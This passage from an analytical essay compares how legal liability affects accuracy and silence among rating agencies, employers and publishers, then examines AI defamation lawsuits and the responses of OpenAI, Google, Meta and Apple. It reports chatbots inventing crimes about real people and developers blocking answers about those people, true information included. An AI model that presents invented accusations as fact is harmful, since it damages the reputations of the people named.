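
A false warning here is a speculative-grade rating on a bond that does not default within a year. Share prices also reacted about half as strongly to downgrades as before, while their reaction to upgrades did not change significantly. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies lowered ratings to protect themselves and that investors learned to discount their downgrades. If the defensive downgrades contained no information and investors could not tell them from the others, the 36% smaller reaction in bond prices would mean that about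 a third of downgrades were defensive.

The evidence that ratings became less accurate is weaker than these odds suggest. Few speculative bonds default in a given year, so the number of false warnings mostly reflects how many bonds have low ratings. A bond with a 5% chance of default deserves a speculative rating, but it will usually survive the year and be counted as a false warning. The raw share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% after the Act, as the economy recovered. The increase appears only after adjusting for the companies' stronger finances. The study also could not have detected a reduction in the errors that Congress most wanted to prevent, because no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, even before the Act.

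deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, found that corporate ratings held steady or became more accurate. He compared ratings from 2004 to mid-2007 with ratings during the crisis and with those from mid-2009 to 2013. In the earliest period, 27.1% of the bonds that defaulted had held an investment-grade rating a year before. In the later periods, none had. After the crisis, the agencies also ranked companies by risk more accurately and gave fewer false warnings.

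Lenders nevertheless relied less on ratings when they set interest rates. deHaan thinks the agencies' failures on mortgage securities had damaged their reputation for corporate ratings too. That damage could also explain why investors reacted less to downgrades, but not why they reacted to upgrades as much as before. However, his results are poor evidence that liability improved accuracy. Missed defaults had already fallen to zero between July 2007 and June 2009, when the agencies faced severe public criticism but Congress had not yet changed the law.

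There is better evidence that liability improved upgrades, the riskier statements for an agency to make. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies’ Reliance* (2022) examines how many quarters of financial statements had pointed to an upgrade before an agency granted one. After the Act, agencies waited for more quarters, mainly in industries with a high risk of litigation, and fewer of the resulting upgrades were followed by a reversal or default. Waiting for another set of accounts is a form of verification, though it delays good news about companies that deserve it. The Act had little effect on downgrades in this study, which is hard to reconcile with a wave of defensive downgrades.

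Caution may also have hurt the companies being rated. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that low-rated companies borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar unrated companies. Low-rated companies lose a lot from a further downgrade, so they may have cut back to avoid one.

### Ratings that disappeared from the prospectus

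Another part of the Act led rating agencies to refuse, within a day, to be named in registration statements. A company that sells securities to the public must file one of these statements, which includes a prospectus for investors. Experts who consent to being named in it are liable for material misstatements in the parts they certify, unless they can show that they investigated reasonably. An SEC rule had exempted rating agencies from this liability until Dodd-Frank abolished the exemption on 22 July 2010.

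The three main agencies then opposed the use of their ratings in these documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*. This was a particular problem for asset-backed bonds, which repay investors from a pool of loans such as car loans. Many investors could buy only bonds with certain ratings, and if a sale depended on a rating, SEC rules required the prospectus to disclose that rating. Issuers could not comply without the agencies' consent.

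Deutsch (2011), who represented an industry group whose members included rating agencies, told Congress that "the entire securitization market shut down" (*ASF Testimony re Rule 436(g) & OLA*). The shutdown he described was very short. Late on the same day, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not recommend action against issuers who left ratings out during the next six months. Ford went ahead with a sale it had postponed and increased it from $1.08bn to $1.387bn, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Prices ABS Amid Uncertainty*.

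The agencies still refused consent in November, so the SEC staff extended the relief "pending further notice" in its letter *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010). The Massachusetts attorney general objected and urged the SEC to enforce its disclosure rule. A House committee voted 31–19 to restore the agencies' exemption, according to Treasury & Risk's *House Panel Backs Axing Rating Liability* (2011). The bill did not advance after August of that year, according to ProPublica's *Asset-Backed Market Stabilization Act of 2011* (2011).

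The SEC later reduced its own reliance on ratings. In a rule on asset-backed bonds, the SEC (2014) removed ratings from the conditions for shelf registration, which lets an issuer register once and sell bonds in several batches. In May 2025, the Code of Federal Regulations' *(Item 1120) Ratings* still contained the requirement to disclose ratings in the prospectus.

The agencies kept rating bonds and withdrew their ratings only from the document that would have made them liable as experts. Investors could still find the ratings elsewhere. A developer that keeps a feature in most countries but removes it where lawsuits are likely makes a similar choice. Because the agencies never accepted expert liability, nobody learned whether it would have made their ratings more accurate.

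Higher fees might not have solved the problem, because an agency's fee is small compared with what investors can lose. Suppose an agency had earned 0.05% of the value of Ford's bonds, or about $0.7m. A successful claim for 1% of their value would have cost it nearly $14m. The agencies also had strong bargaining power because the three largest held 97% of the regulated US market. Issuers had almost no alternative, and the SEC had to choose between relaxing its rule and keeping the registered market closed.

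### References that give only dates and job titles

Former employers face a similar choice when somebody asks for a reference. A candid reference can help the next employer avoid a bad appointment, but the employee may sue for defamation if they think it is false. Employers that want to avoid liability often give only job titles and dates of employment, according to Akerman's *Job References in the #MeToo Era*. An employer can confirm those facts from payroll records in minutes, but would find it much harder to defend a manager's opinion that somebody was unreliable.

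ALEC's *Employment Reference Immunity Act*, a model bill from a lobbying group, cites a 1995 survey in which 63% of responding employers said they would no longer give certain information. The survey relies on employers' own accounts and doesn't show how much of their caution came from a realistic fear of losing a lawsuit. The common law already gave them a conditional privilege, which generally protects references given in good faith.

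Many states passed laws in the 1990s to protect employers further. Texas gave employers immunity for what they disclosed about job performance unless the employee could prove that the employer knew the information was false and disclosed it with malice or reckless disregard for the truth. Ten years later, no court had interpreted the law and most employers still gave neutral references, according to *How does the Texas job reference law affect what I can say* from Business Management Daily, an advice site for managers. There seems to be no careful study of whether immunity laws made references more informative. The Texas law may also have changed little, since it largely restated protections courts already gave.

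Even a large reduction in liability might not have persuaded employers to say more. Suppose a candid reference has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs $50,000 to defend. The expected cost is $5. Immunity that halves the risk reduces that cost to $2.50, but the former employer still earns nothing from the reference, while the next employer might save thousands of dollars by avoiding a bad hire. Since 2019, California has protected employers that disclose certain information about sexual harassment, but this protection gives them little reason to disclose it.

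### Company forecasts

Companies have more reason than former employers to speak, because investors value information about future sales and profits. But if a company forecasts strong profits and then misses them, its share price may fall and shareholders may sue. In 1995, Congress tried to encourage forecasts by creating a safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. It protects a forward-looking statement from private lawsuits if the company labels it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also applies if the plaintiff cannot prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false.

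Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) studied technology and drug companies before and after the Act. More of them issued forecasts afterwards, and the increase was larger among those at greater risk of being sued. The researchers found no clear sign that forecasts became less accurate. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had been suppressing useful information. However, the late 1990s were also boom years for technology companies, which may have issued more forecasts because they had good news to announce and investors were eager to hear it.

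Liability can also encourage disclosure. If a company says nothing about a bad quarter, shareholders may sue over the delay when it has to publish its results a few weeks later. Skinner (1994) found that managers were more likely to give early warning of large disappointments than of other earnings news, and argued that fear of lawsuits was one reason. Liability can therefore lead a company to release bad news sooner, even as it discourages optimistic forecasts.

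Dodd-Frank, by contrast, removed credit ratings from the same safe harbour. Ratings also differ from forecasts in who loses money when they are too cautious. A company that forecasts too little profit may lower its own share price, but when a rating agency is too pessimistic, the borrower pays higher interest.

### Charts and mushrooms

American courts have treated some publishers as makers of defective products. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Ninth Circuit considered a plane crash near Las Vegas and a chart for approaching the airport. The chart's numbers were correct, but its two drawings of the approach, one from above and one from the side, appeared to share a scale when they did not. The court treated the chart as a product and accepted that its misleading design made it defective.

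In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court upheld strict liability against Jeppesen after a cargo plane hit a mountain in Alaska. Jeppesen objected that it had only drawn an approach procedure written by the government, but the court held it responsible for the chart it sold. Chart publishers therefore had a legal reason to check their sources as well as their own drawings.

The Ninth Circuit refused to extend this rule to an ordinary book in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, and had bought finished copies from a British publisher. The court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book, and that Putnam had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy.

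The court compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, since both are technical tools that people use mechanically, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It also worried that strict liability would discourage people from publishing ideas. The distinction is hard to apply in some cases, because somebody deciding whether to eat a mushroom may follow a guide as literally as a pilot follows a chart. A chatbot is even harder to classify, and the European directive raises the same difficulty, although the court suggested that software might sometimes count as a product.

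Jeppesen sold specialised charts that it could check against aviation data, to customers who depended on their accuracy. To check its books, Putnam would have needed an expert in every subject they covered. Jeppesen kept selling charts after the rulings, so strict liability did not drive it out of the market. There is no good before-and-after evidence on whether its charts became more accurate, or whether *Winter* made publishers of guidebooks less careful.

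### Why the sellers responded differently

The scoring rule for chatbots helps to explain these differences once it includes the cost of silence. Suppose a seller gains G from a correct statement, loses L from a wrong one and loses S by staying silent. If c is the probability that the statement is right, speaking is worthwhile when

c > (L − S)/(G + L).

For a former employer, G and S are close to zero, so the confidence it needs before speaking is close to 100% however small L is. Immunity that leaves any risk may therefore change very little. A company with bad news also faces a legal risk if it stays silent. If G = 1, L = 3 and S = 2, it should speak when it is more than 25% confident. If S were 0, the threshold would be 75%.

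Rating agencies fit the rule less neatly because borrowers usually pay them whether or not their ratings prove right. This gives them a reason to keep issuing ratings, but the law gives them much less reason to avoid ratings that are too low than ratings that are too high. They seem to have checked more where checking was easy, by waiting for more accounts before an upgrade. When they would have become liable as experts for ratings in a prospectus, they refused to let issuers include the ratings.

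A chatbot developer can resemble either a chart publisher or a former employer. If a hospital pays for a tool that looks up drug doses, the developer can check answers against a fixed reference, and the hospital will complain if the tool keeps refusing to answer. Liability is then likely to encourage the developer to check its answers, for much the same reasons that a chart publisher checks its charts. If someone asks a free chatbot whether a neighbour has a criminal record, the developer has as little reason as a former employer to give a full answer.

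## Do courts reward accuracy or warnings?

What courts accept as a defence partly determines whether a developer checks its answers, as a chart publisher does, or stays silent, as former employers often do. If a one-line warning defeats every claim, the developer has no legal reason to do either. Courts in Georgia, Munich, Delaware and Illinois have ruled on false statements by AI systems and given warnings very different weight.

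### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts the conversation. ChatGPT accurately summarized the passages Riehl pasted in, but when he gave it a link to the complaint, it replied that it could not open documents on the internet. He tried the link twice more, and ChatGPT eventually invented a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog.

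Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company in May 2025 without a trial, on three independent grounds: the summary had no defamatory meaning, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover.

Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact without checking it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and he had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings. During the conversation, ChatGPT had also stated that it could not open the link and that its information ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit began.

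On fault, Walters offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed. Judge Cason also treated him as a public figure, so he needed clear and convincing evidence of actual malice (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to avoid such errors and warn users about them, and Walters did not try to rebut that testimony.

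Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. He could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Cason therefore counted both OpenAI's warnings and its work to reduce errors in its favor. AEI concludes that her ruling encourages developers to do both and journalists to verify what a chatbot tells them. But each ground was enough to decide the case, so a developer doesn't need to show that it took care if its warnings show that the output had no defamatory meaning.

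Walters argued that releasing a system known to hallucinate was itself negligent. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, and that a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without being liable for every error. This overstates the effect of strict liability, which, as Wentworth argues, is not a ban. Cason's concern is more realistic for a free feature, however.

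### If a disclaimer is enough

According to Eric Goldman's blog, lawsuits like this one are pointless if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat them. Developers would then display a disclaimer and spend no more on accuracy than their customers demanded.

A disclaimer can have this effect even if it defeats only some claims. In the earlier example, the developer of the feature that earns $1.0m a year verifies its answers once the liability ratio passes 0.375. Suppose every victim would recover in full without a disclaimer. A disclaimer that defeats half the claims lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.5, and the developer still verifies the answers. One that defeats 70% of claims lowers it to 0.3, and the developer leaves the answers unverified.

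Cason's reasoning may protect developers in fewer cases than this objection assumes, because Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. Someone who asks a chatbot about a new neighbour has no inside knowledge and may never have caught the system in an error. ChatGPT had also given Riehl specific reasons to doubt the summary, beyond its standing disclaimer. A commentary on Inforrm, a media law blog, suggests that disclaimers may carry less weight as people trust AI systems more and stop checking their answers.

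If that is right, greater accuracy could weaken the disclaimer defence. Suppose a chatbot makes 200 false accusations a year, each of which leads to a claim, and users are so wary of it that its disclaimer defeats 95% of the claims, leaving ten. The developer then cuts the false accusations to 40, and users come to trust the system so much that the disclaimer defeats only half the claims. Now 20 survive, although the system defames far fewer people. Cason's ruling on fault has the opposite effect, because the developer can use the improvement as evidence that it took care.

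That evidence is about a developer's efforts more than its results. According to Eric Goldman's blog, OpenAI, as the leading company, more or less sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller developers may struggle to. A standard based on what the leading companies already do gives those companies little legal reason to do more.

Winning was also expensive. OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms, and the court had earlier refused to dismiss the case, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. A more accurate system makes fewer false statements that people can sue over, but it does not reduce the cost of defending against a weak claim.

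Disclaimers may matter more when the injured person is the user, as in the Florida pastor's suit over ChatGPT's health advice, filed in California state court, according to Law360. But the pastor alleges a serious physical injury, whereas Walters admitted he had suffered no loss.

### Precautions that a plaintiff could propose

Walters lost on negligence partly because he never showed what OpenAI should have done differently. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, the law professor Eugene Volokh borrows the approach of design defect law to suggest several precautions a plaintiff could propose.

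Volokh's simplest proposal is for developers to check that any quotation in an answer exists in the training data. In many of his tests, most of the quotations that AI programs attributed to real people or sources were wrong. A search for exact matches would catch invented quotations, but the developer would have to keep a searchable copy of an enormous collection of text. The search would also miss real quotations attributed to the wrong person and false accusations written without quotation marks.

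If checking quotations proves infeasible, Volokh suggests that the system could stop using quotation marks except in fiction and hypothetical examples, so that readers would be less likely to take invented words as genuine. This change would be easy to make, but false statements would still be false. Readers would also lose a useful sign that a genuine quotation is exact.

Volokh's most ambitious proposal is for the system to recheck any answer that seems to accuse somebody of misconduct. He asked GPT-4 for real examples of American law professors who had been convicted of crimes. Its answer named one who had supposedly faced allegations of plagiarism. When he asked for more detail, its next answer was an apology and a retraction. Volokh argues that if a system can correct itself when a user asks a second question, it could perhaps do so before showing the first answer.

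Running the model twice costs more, although the developer would need to do so only for accusations. The loss of true statements may be a bigger drawback. Suppose 1,000 answers a year accuse a named person of misconduct, and 50 of them are false. A recheck that withdraws 80% of the false accusations and 10% of the true ones removes 40 false statements and 95 true ones. The developer would still be pleased with the result, because nobody can win a defamation case over a true statement, so it faces 80% fewer potential claims. A recheck that used outside sources instead of a second run of the model might withdraw fewer true statements, but it would cost more.

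Volokh accepts that courts may reject some of these designs as technically infeasible or too damaging to a product's usefulness. He also thinks it matters whether a company considered the risk to reputations at all. He found that a 100-page OpenAI document on GPT-4 discusses hate speech, self-harm and other dangers in detail but never mentions libel, defamation or reputation.

If a court accepted one of these precautions as part of reasonable care, developers would probably adopt it quickly, at least if it were cheap.

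### Google's own words in Munich

Checking an answer is easier when the system has just retrieved the pages the answer relies on. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results, work this way. In January 2026, one falsely linked a Munich publisher to scams. The search combined the name of the publisher's online shop with *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam"), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested.

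The overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, ignored letters and frequent name changes. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. Its first listed source, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary applied for an interim injunction, and on 28 May the Munich Regional Court granted most of what they asked for (LG München I, 2026). It held that the overviews were Google's own statements, because the AI system had evaluated the search results, written an answer in its own words and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google therefore could not rely on the German rule that a search engine has to act only after somebody alerts it to an obvious violation. The applicants did not have to prove fault, because German law does not require it for an injunction.

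Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI-generated information blindly and can check it by following the links. The court replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with more research. German courts treat newspaper headlines the same way, because many people read only the headline. The court added that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link themselves.

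The Munich ruling leaves open whether a prominent warning beside the text would have helped Google, but it probably would not have helped much, because the court's main point was that the possibility of checking a false statement does not excuse it. Cason asked what a reader in Riehl's position would have believed, whereas the Munich court focused on what Google could have checked. It found that Google could at least have compared the overview with the linked pages but did not, even after the publishers complained.

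The Munich court classed the claim that the publisher was known for dubious business practices as an opinion, but still prohibited Google from making it because it rested on false facts. The court also gave the opinion less protection than usual because an algorithm produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction. A developer that responds to liability by making its system's accusations vaguer could therefore still lose there.

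The court's reasoning favours checking claims, but its injunction may lead Google to block overviews instead. By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed and told readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. This did not end the case, because Google had not given a binding promise to stop and could not rule out that its algorithms would repeat the old claims. Each violation of the injunction can bring a fine of up to €250,000. If people searched for the publisher 20,000 times a year, and an improved system repeated a prohibited claim once in 10,000 searches, Google would expect two violations a year. It could avoid them by showing no overview for searches that include the publisher's name, and would lose almost nothing by doing so.

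Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) argues that no developer can make AI answers completely accurate, so Google might remove AI Overviews in Germany if a higher court upholds the judgment. It adds that some chatbot companies might leave any country that adopts the same rule, because they have no service without generated answers. Such withdrawals are possible, but the order covers only eight kinds of statement about two companies and awards no damages. The court also considered whether a duty to check might begin only after a complaint, but it did not need to decide because the publishers had complained.

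The Munich court worried less than Cason did about the loss of a useful product. It thought people could use the internet perfectly well without AI Overviews, and noted that Google had offered no evidence that liability would make AI in search engines impossible.

Google said that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No higher court seems to have ruled yet, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the injunction as in force in its entry *Germany*. Other German courts may not follow Munich. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the judgment with another German decision and finds that the two courts differed in how they decided when an AI system's output is the provider's own statement.

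### When the falsehood continues after a complaint

A public figure can more easily show actual malice if the company received a complaint and its system then kept making the same accusation.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was generating false statements about him. A Google employee contacted him, but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received two written complaints from him in July and August 2025. His lawsuit covers 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly generated after those complaints, including claims that he had sexually assaulted several women and had a criminal record. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

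In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She reasoned that the written complaints might have identified the same false claims and reached the people responsible for the system, who might then have failed to act when they could have. Walters had presented no comparable evidence that OpenAI knew about the false statement. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but Adams did not require this so early in the case. The cost and feasibility of a correction may therefore matter later.

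Adams also declined to decide whether Google's disclaimers defeated the claim. She had no evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. In Delaware, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the reader believed the accusation, so a reader's doubts would not protect Google the way Riehl's doubts helped protect OpenAI.

The ruling does not show that Starbuck is likely to win. At this stage, he only had to show that success was possible, and Walters also got past a motion to dismiss before he lost. Google's AI allegedly generated a statement that it had spread falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Adams even accepted, for now, that this might be true, though the figure could easily be another hallucination. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence that the responsible people at Google acted with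 actual malice.

James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, sued Google in Illinois. He alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview falsely reported that he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia". According to his complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. If so, comparing the overview with the cited article, the kind of check the Munich court had in mind, would have caught the error.

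In Keene's defamation suit, Google argued that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of its disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the suit to continue. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact. As a limited public figure, Keene must prove actual malice.

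Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He alleges that he complained to Google several times starting in May 2025, that it privately apologized for an "unknown error", and that its overviews still contained false claims about him in September 2026. Google had not responded to the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day.

Some of the later statements about Keene differ from those he first complained about. In June 2026, an overview allegedly repeated the claim about a life sentence, but another in September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". A complaint about one false claim may not prove that Google knew a different one was false. If courts require the complaint to closely match the later claim, a developer could remove each claim as somebody reports it and do little about the cause. If they accept a general warning that the system keeps inventing crimes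 about a person, the developer will have more reason to check everything it generates about them.

### Why a complaint may lead to a block

Blocking answers about each person who complains can be much cheaper than improving the whole system. In the earlier example, the unverified feature makes 100 harmful false statements a year. Suppose each one concerns a different public figure, five of them find out and complain, and blocking answers about a person costs $1,000. The developer can remove most of its legal risk for $5,000, whereas verification costs $300,000. But blocking protects only those five people, and verification would have prevented 80 of the 100 false statements.

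Complaints can also lead a developer to remove true statements. A politician with a criminal conviction might claim that a chatbot's account of it is false. Investigating the claim costs the developer money, and reporting the conviction earns it almost nothing, so it might block the topic without finding out who is right. A court could reduce this problem by requiring evidence that the statement is false before treating a complaint as proof that the developer knew, but a cautious developer might block the topic anyway.

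A complaint is still useful when it reveals an error the developer can correct at its source. If a system confuses two people with the same name, correcting that error may also help it distinguish other people who share a name.

The table compares the main rules, on the assumption that the developer chooses the cheapest response that a court would accept.

| Legal rule | Cheapest lawful response | Likely effect on truthfulness |
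|---|---|---|
| A general disclaimer defeats the claim, as a broad reading of *Walters* would allow | Display the disclaimer | Little or none, unless customers demand accuracy |
| Negligence, judged by industry practice | Match the leading developers and keep records of the work | Weaker developers improve, but the leaders have little legal reason to do more |
| Negligence, judged by a specific precaution such as Volokh's | Adopt that precaution | Fewer false accusations, with some true statements lost if the check is crude |
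| Actual malice, shown by inaction after a complaint, as *Starbuck* and *Keene* allege | Block or correct answers about the person who complained | Fewer falsehoods about people who complain, little change for others and some loss of true information |
| An order to stop without proof of fault, as in Munich | Compare answers with their sources if the topic is valuable, and otherwise block it | More accurate answers on valuable topics and silence on others |

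## What have developers done after being sued or accused?

Developers have, in a few cases, blocked their systems from answering questions about people who had complained. But companies have also withdrawn features when nobody had threatened to sue, and kept features running during lawsuits. They rarely cite a lawsuit as the reason for a change, so we usually have to infer the cause.

### How to judge the cause

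When a developer changes a chatbot soon after a legal threat, the timing is weak evidence that the threat caused the change, because legal threats often arrive together with bad publicity and questions from politicians. The evidence is better when the change closely matches the claim. If a man threatens to sue over a false statement about him and the chatbot then stops mentioning him but still discusses other people, the threat is a likely cause.

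Comparing cases also helps show whether a lawsuit caused a change. If companies make the same kind of change without any legal threat, publicity alone can cause it. A lawsuit is not always enough if a company is sued and changes nothing. The company's own explanation deserves some weight, but a defendant has a reason not to link a product change to a pending case.

The table lists six cases by the date of the change and rates the evidence that tort liability was the cause.

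| Accusation | Change | What stayed available | Evidence for tort liability as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Australian mayor threatens to sue OpenAI, 2023 | ChatGPT stops producing his name, probably from April 2023 | Answers through OpenAI's programming interface | Strong |
| The BBC complains to Apple, December 2024 | Apple suspends AI summaries of news alerts, January 2025 | Summaries for other kinds of app | Weak |
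| Robby Starbuck sues Meta, April 2025 | Meta settles and promises fewer false answers, August 2025 | The whole chatbot | Strong for the settlement, unclear for any gain in accuracy |
| A US senator accuses Google of defamation, autumn 2025 | Google removes its Gemma model from a public website, by 3 November 2025 | Access for developers | Moderate |
| Families sue Character.AI, from October 2024 | Under-18s lose open-ended chat, by 25 November 2025 | Chat for adults, other features for teenagers | Moderate to strong |
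| The Guardian reports misleading health answers, January 2026 | Google removes AI summaries for two searches, January 2026 | Summaries for reworded searches | Weak |

None of the companies' public statements about these changes gives an error rate from before and after.

### The names ChatGPT would not produce

ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, a mayor who had exposed corporate misconduct as a whistleblower, had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. In April 2023, within that deadline, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024).

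The filter blocked true statements about Hood as well as false ones. ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error message whenever his name came up, so users could not learn that he was the whistleblower. The filter screened the model's output but did not correct the model, and developers who used OpenAI's programming interface could still get answers about him.

In late 2024, users listed five more names that had the same effect, and the likely reasons vary. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against Jonathan Turley, a law professor, who wrote about it but had not sued. Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained online how to use European privacy law to make OpenAI delete its data about him, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. If such a request led to the block, the cause was regulation. Jonathan Zittrain, another law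 professor, had not complained, and nobody could explain why David Faber was on the list. OpenAI lifted the block on the fifth name, David Mayer, and said one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

Techdirt dismissed the explanations for the blocks as speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the agreement with Hood and that OpenAI had never disputed his reporting. The evidence supports him about Hood, since a Techdirt reader had noticed that ChatGPT failed on Hood's name about a month after the threat to sue. OpenAI's silence is very weak evidence for his explanation of the other blocked names.

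ChatGPT did not filter the name of Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI in 2023. Ars Technica tested his name in late 2024, while his lawsuit was still in progress. OpenAI may have expected to win that case, as it later did. Hood had not yet sued, and a filter was an easy way to stop him from doing so.

### A senator's letter about Gemma

Gemma is a family of small AI models that developers can download and build into their own products. Google also offered it in AI Studio, a website for AI application developers that people without technical skills could use too. In October 2025, Starbuck sued Google over false accusations that he attributed partly to Gemma. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, questioned a Google executive about the case at a Senate hearing.

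Senator Marsha Blackburn reported that Google's Gemma model had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. It dated the supposed events to a 1987 state senate campaign, although her campaign was in 1998, and cited links that led to error pages or unrelated articles. In a letter to Google's chief executive, she called the answer defamation. By 3 November, Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced by Blackburn's office in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025). Google said that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, and that it "never intended this to be a consumer tool or model".

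Google removed the model only after Senator Blackburn's letter, although Starbuck had sued earlier, which suggests that political pressure mattered more. But the lawsuit was only weeks old, and the letter also increased Google's legal risk, because Blackburn could have cited it as evidence of actual malice if the model had kept generating the accusation. Political pressure and legal risk are hard to separate here because Blackburn was both a politician and a possible plaintiff.

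The removal did not make Gemma more accurate. Google had mainly stopped offering it directly to the public. In a second letter, Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that developers had already built the model into hundreds of applications (*Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire*, 2025). If one of those applications now defames somebody, its operator will be a more obvious defendant than before, so the change may have moved some of the risk from Google to its customers.

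According to Blackburn, Google replied that hallucinations were unavoidable and that removing Gemma reduced the risk enough. She pointed out that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google already knew how to prevent the problem. Her argument resembles a design defect claim, with Gemini as the safer design. But she described the test three weeks after Gemma's removal, so Google may have corrected Gemini's answer to that question by then. Google also said that hallucinations are a particular challenge for "smaller open models like Gemma" (eWeek, *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Senator Blackburn Alleges Defamation*, 2025). If that is true, a court might find that a model small enough for Gemma's purpose could not feasibly match Gemini's accuracy.

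### News alerts and liver tests

Apple and Google have also withdrawn AI summaries without any reported lawsuit. Apple's feature condensed the alerts on a user's phone into one sentence. In December 2024, it turned a BBC alert into the false claim that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The claim appeared beside the BBC's logo.

The BBC complained that month. In January, Apple promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Press groups replied that a label was not enough, and a Washington Post columnist reported another false summary. Apple then made summaries "temporarily unavailable" for news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps, in italics to distinguish them from ordinary alerts.

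Apple first tried a warning and withdrew the feature when that failed. The BBC could report the error to millions of people, which may have worried Apple more than a lawsuit would have. Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Adding a verification step would not meet that standard, because some errors would remain.

Google's withdrawal in January 2026 was much narrower. The Guardian had reported that AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. The British Liver Trust warned that people with serious liver disease can have normal results and might wrongly think they need no further care. Google removed the overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about "liver function tests". But people who searched for "lft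 reference range" still got an overview, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. Google said it was reviewing that example too.

Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) found that Google showed short excerpts from websites instead of AI Overviews for the two blocked questions. Google has a better defence under Section 230 when it quotes other people's pages than when it writes its own answer. It may not have chosen excerpts for that reason, because its search engine already showed them before AI Overviews existed. Google did not admit an error, and told Gizmodo that its clinicians had found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate".

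In the same weeks, other developers expanded their health features despite the risk of lawsuits over physical injuries. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records, and Anthropic announced tools that summarize patients' test results. The market was large. OpenAI had reported that about a quarter of its 800 million regular users asked a health question every week.

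### Did any complaint lead to better answers?

Of these cases, Meta's settlement with Starbuck comes closest to showing an improvement in accuracy. Starbuck sued for $5m in April 2025 because Meta's chatbot had falsely claimed he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. He had first found such claims in August 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Under the settlement, he became an adviser to Meta on political bias and hallucinations. According to Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*, he and Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in a joint statement that Meta had made "tremendous strides" in improving the chatbot's accuracy since the company began talking to him.

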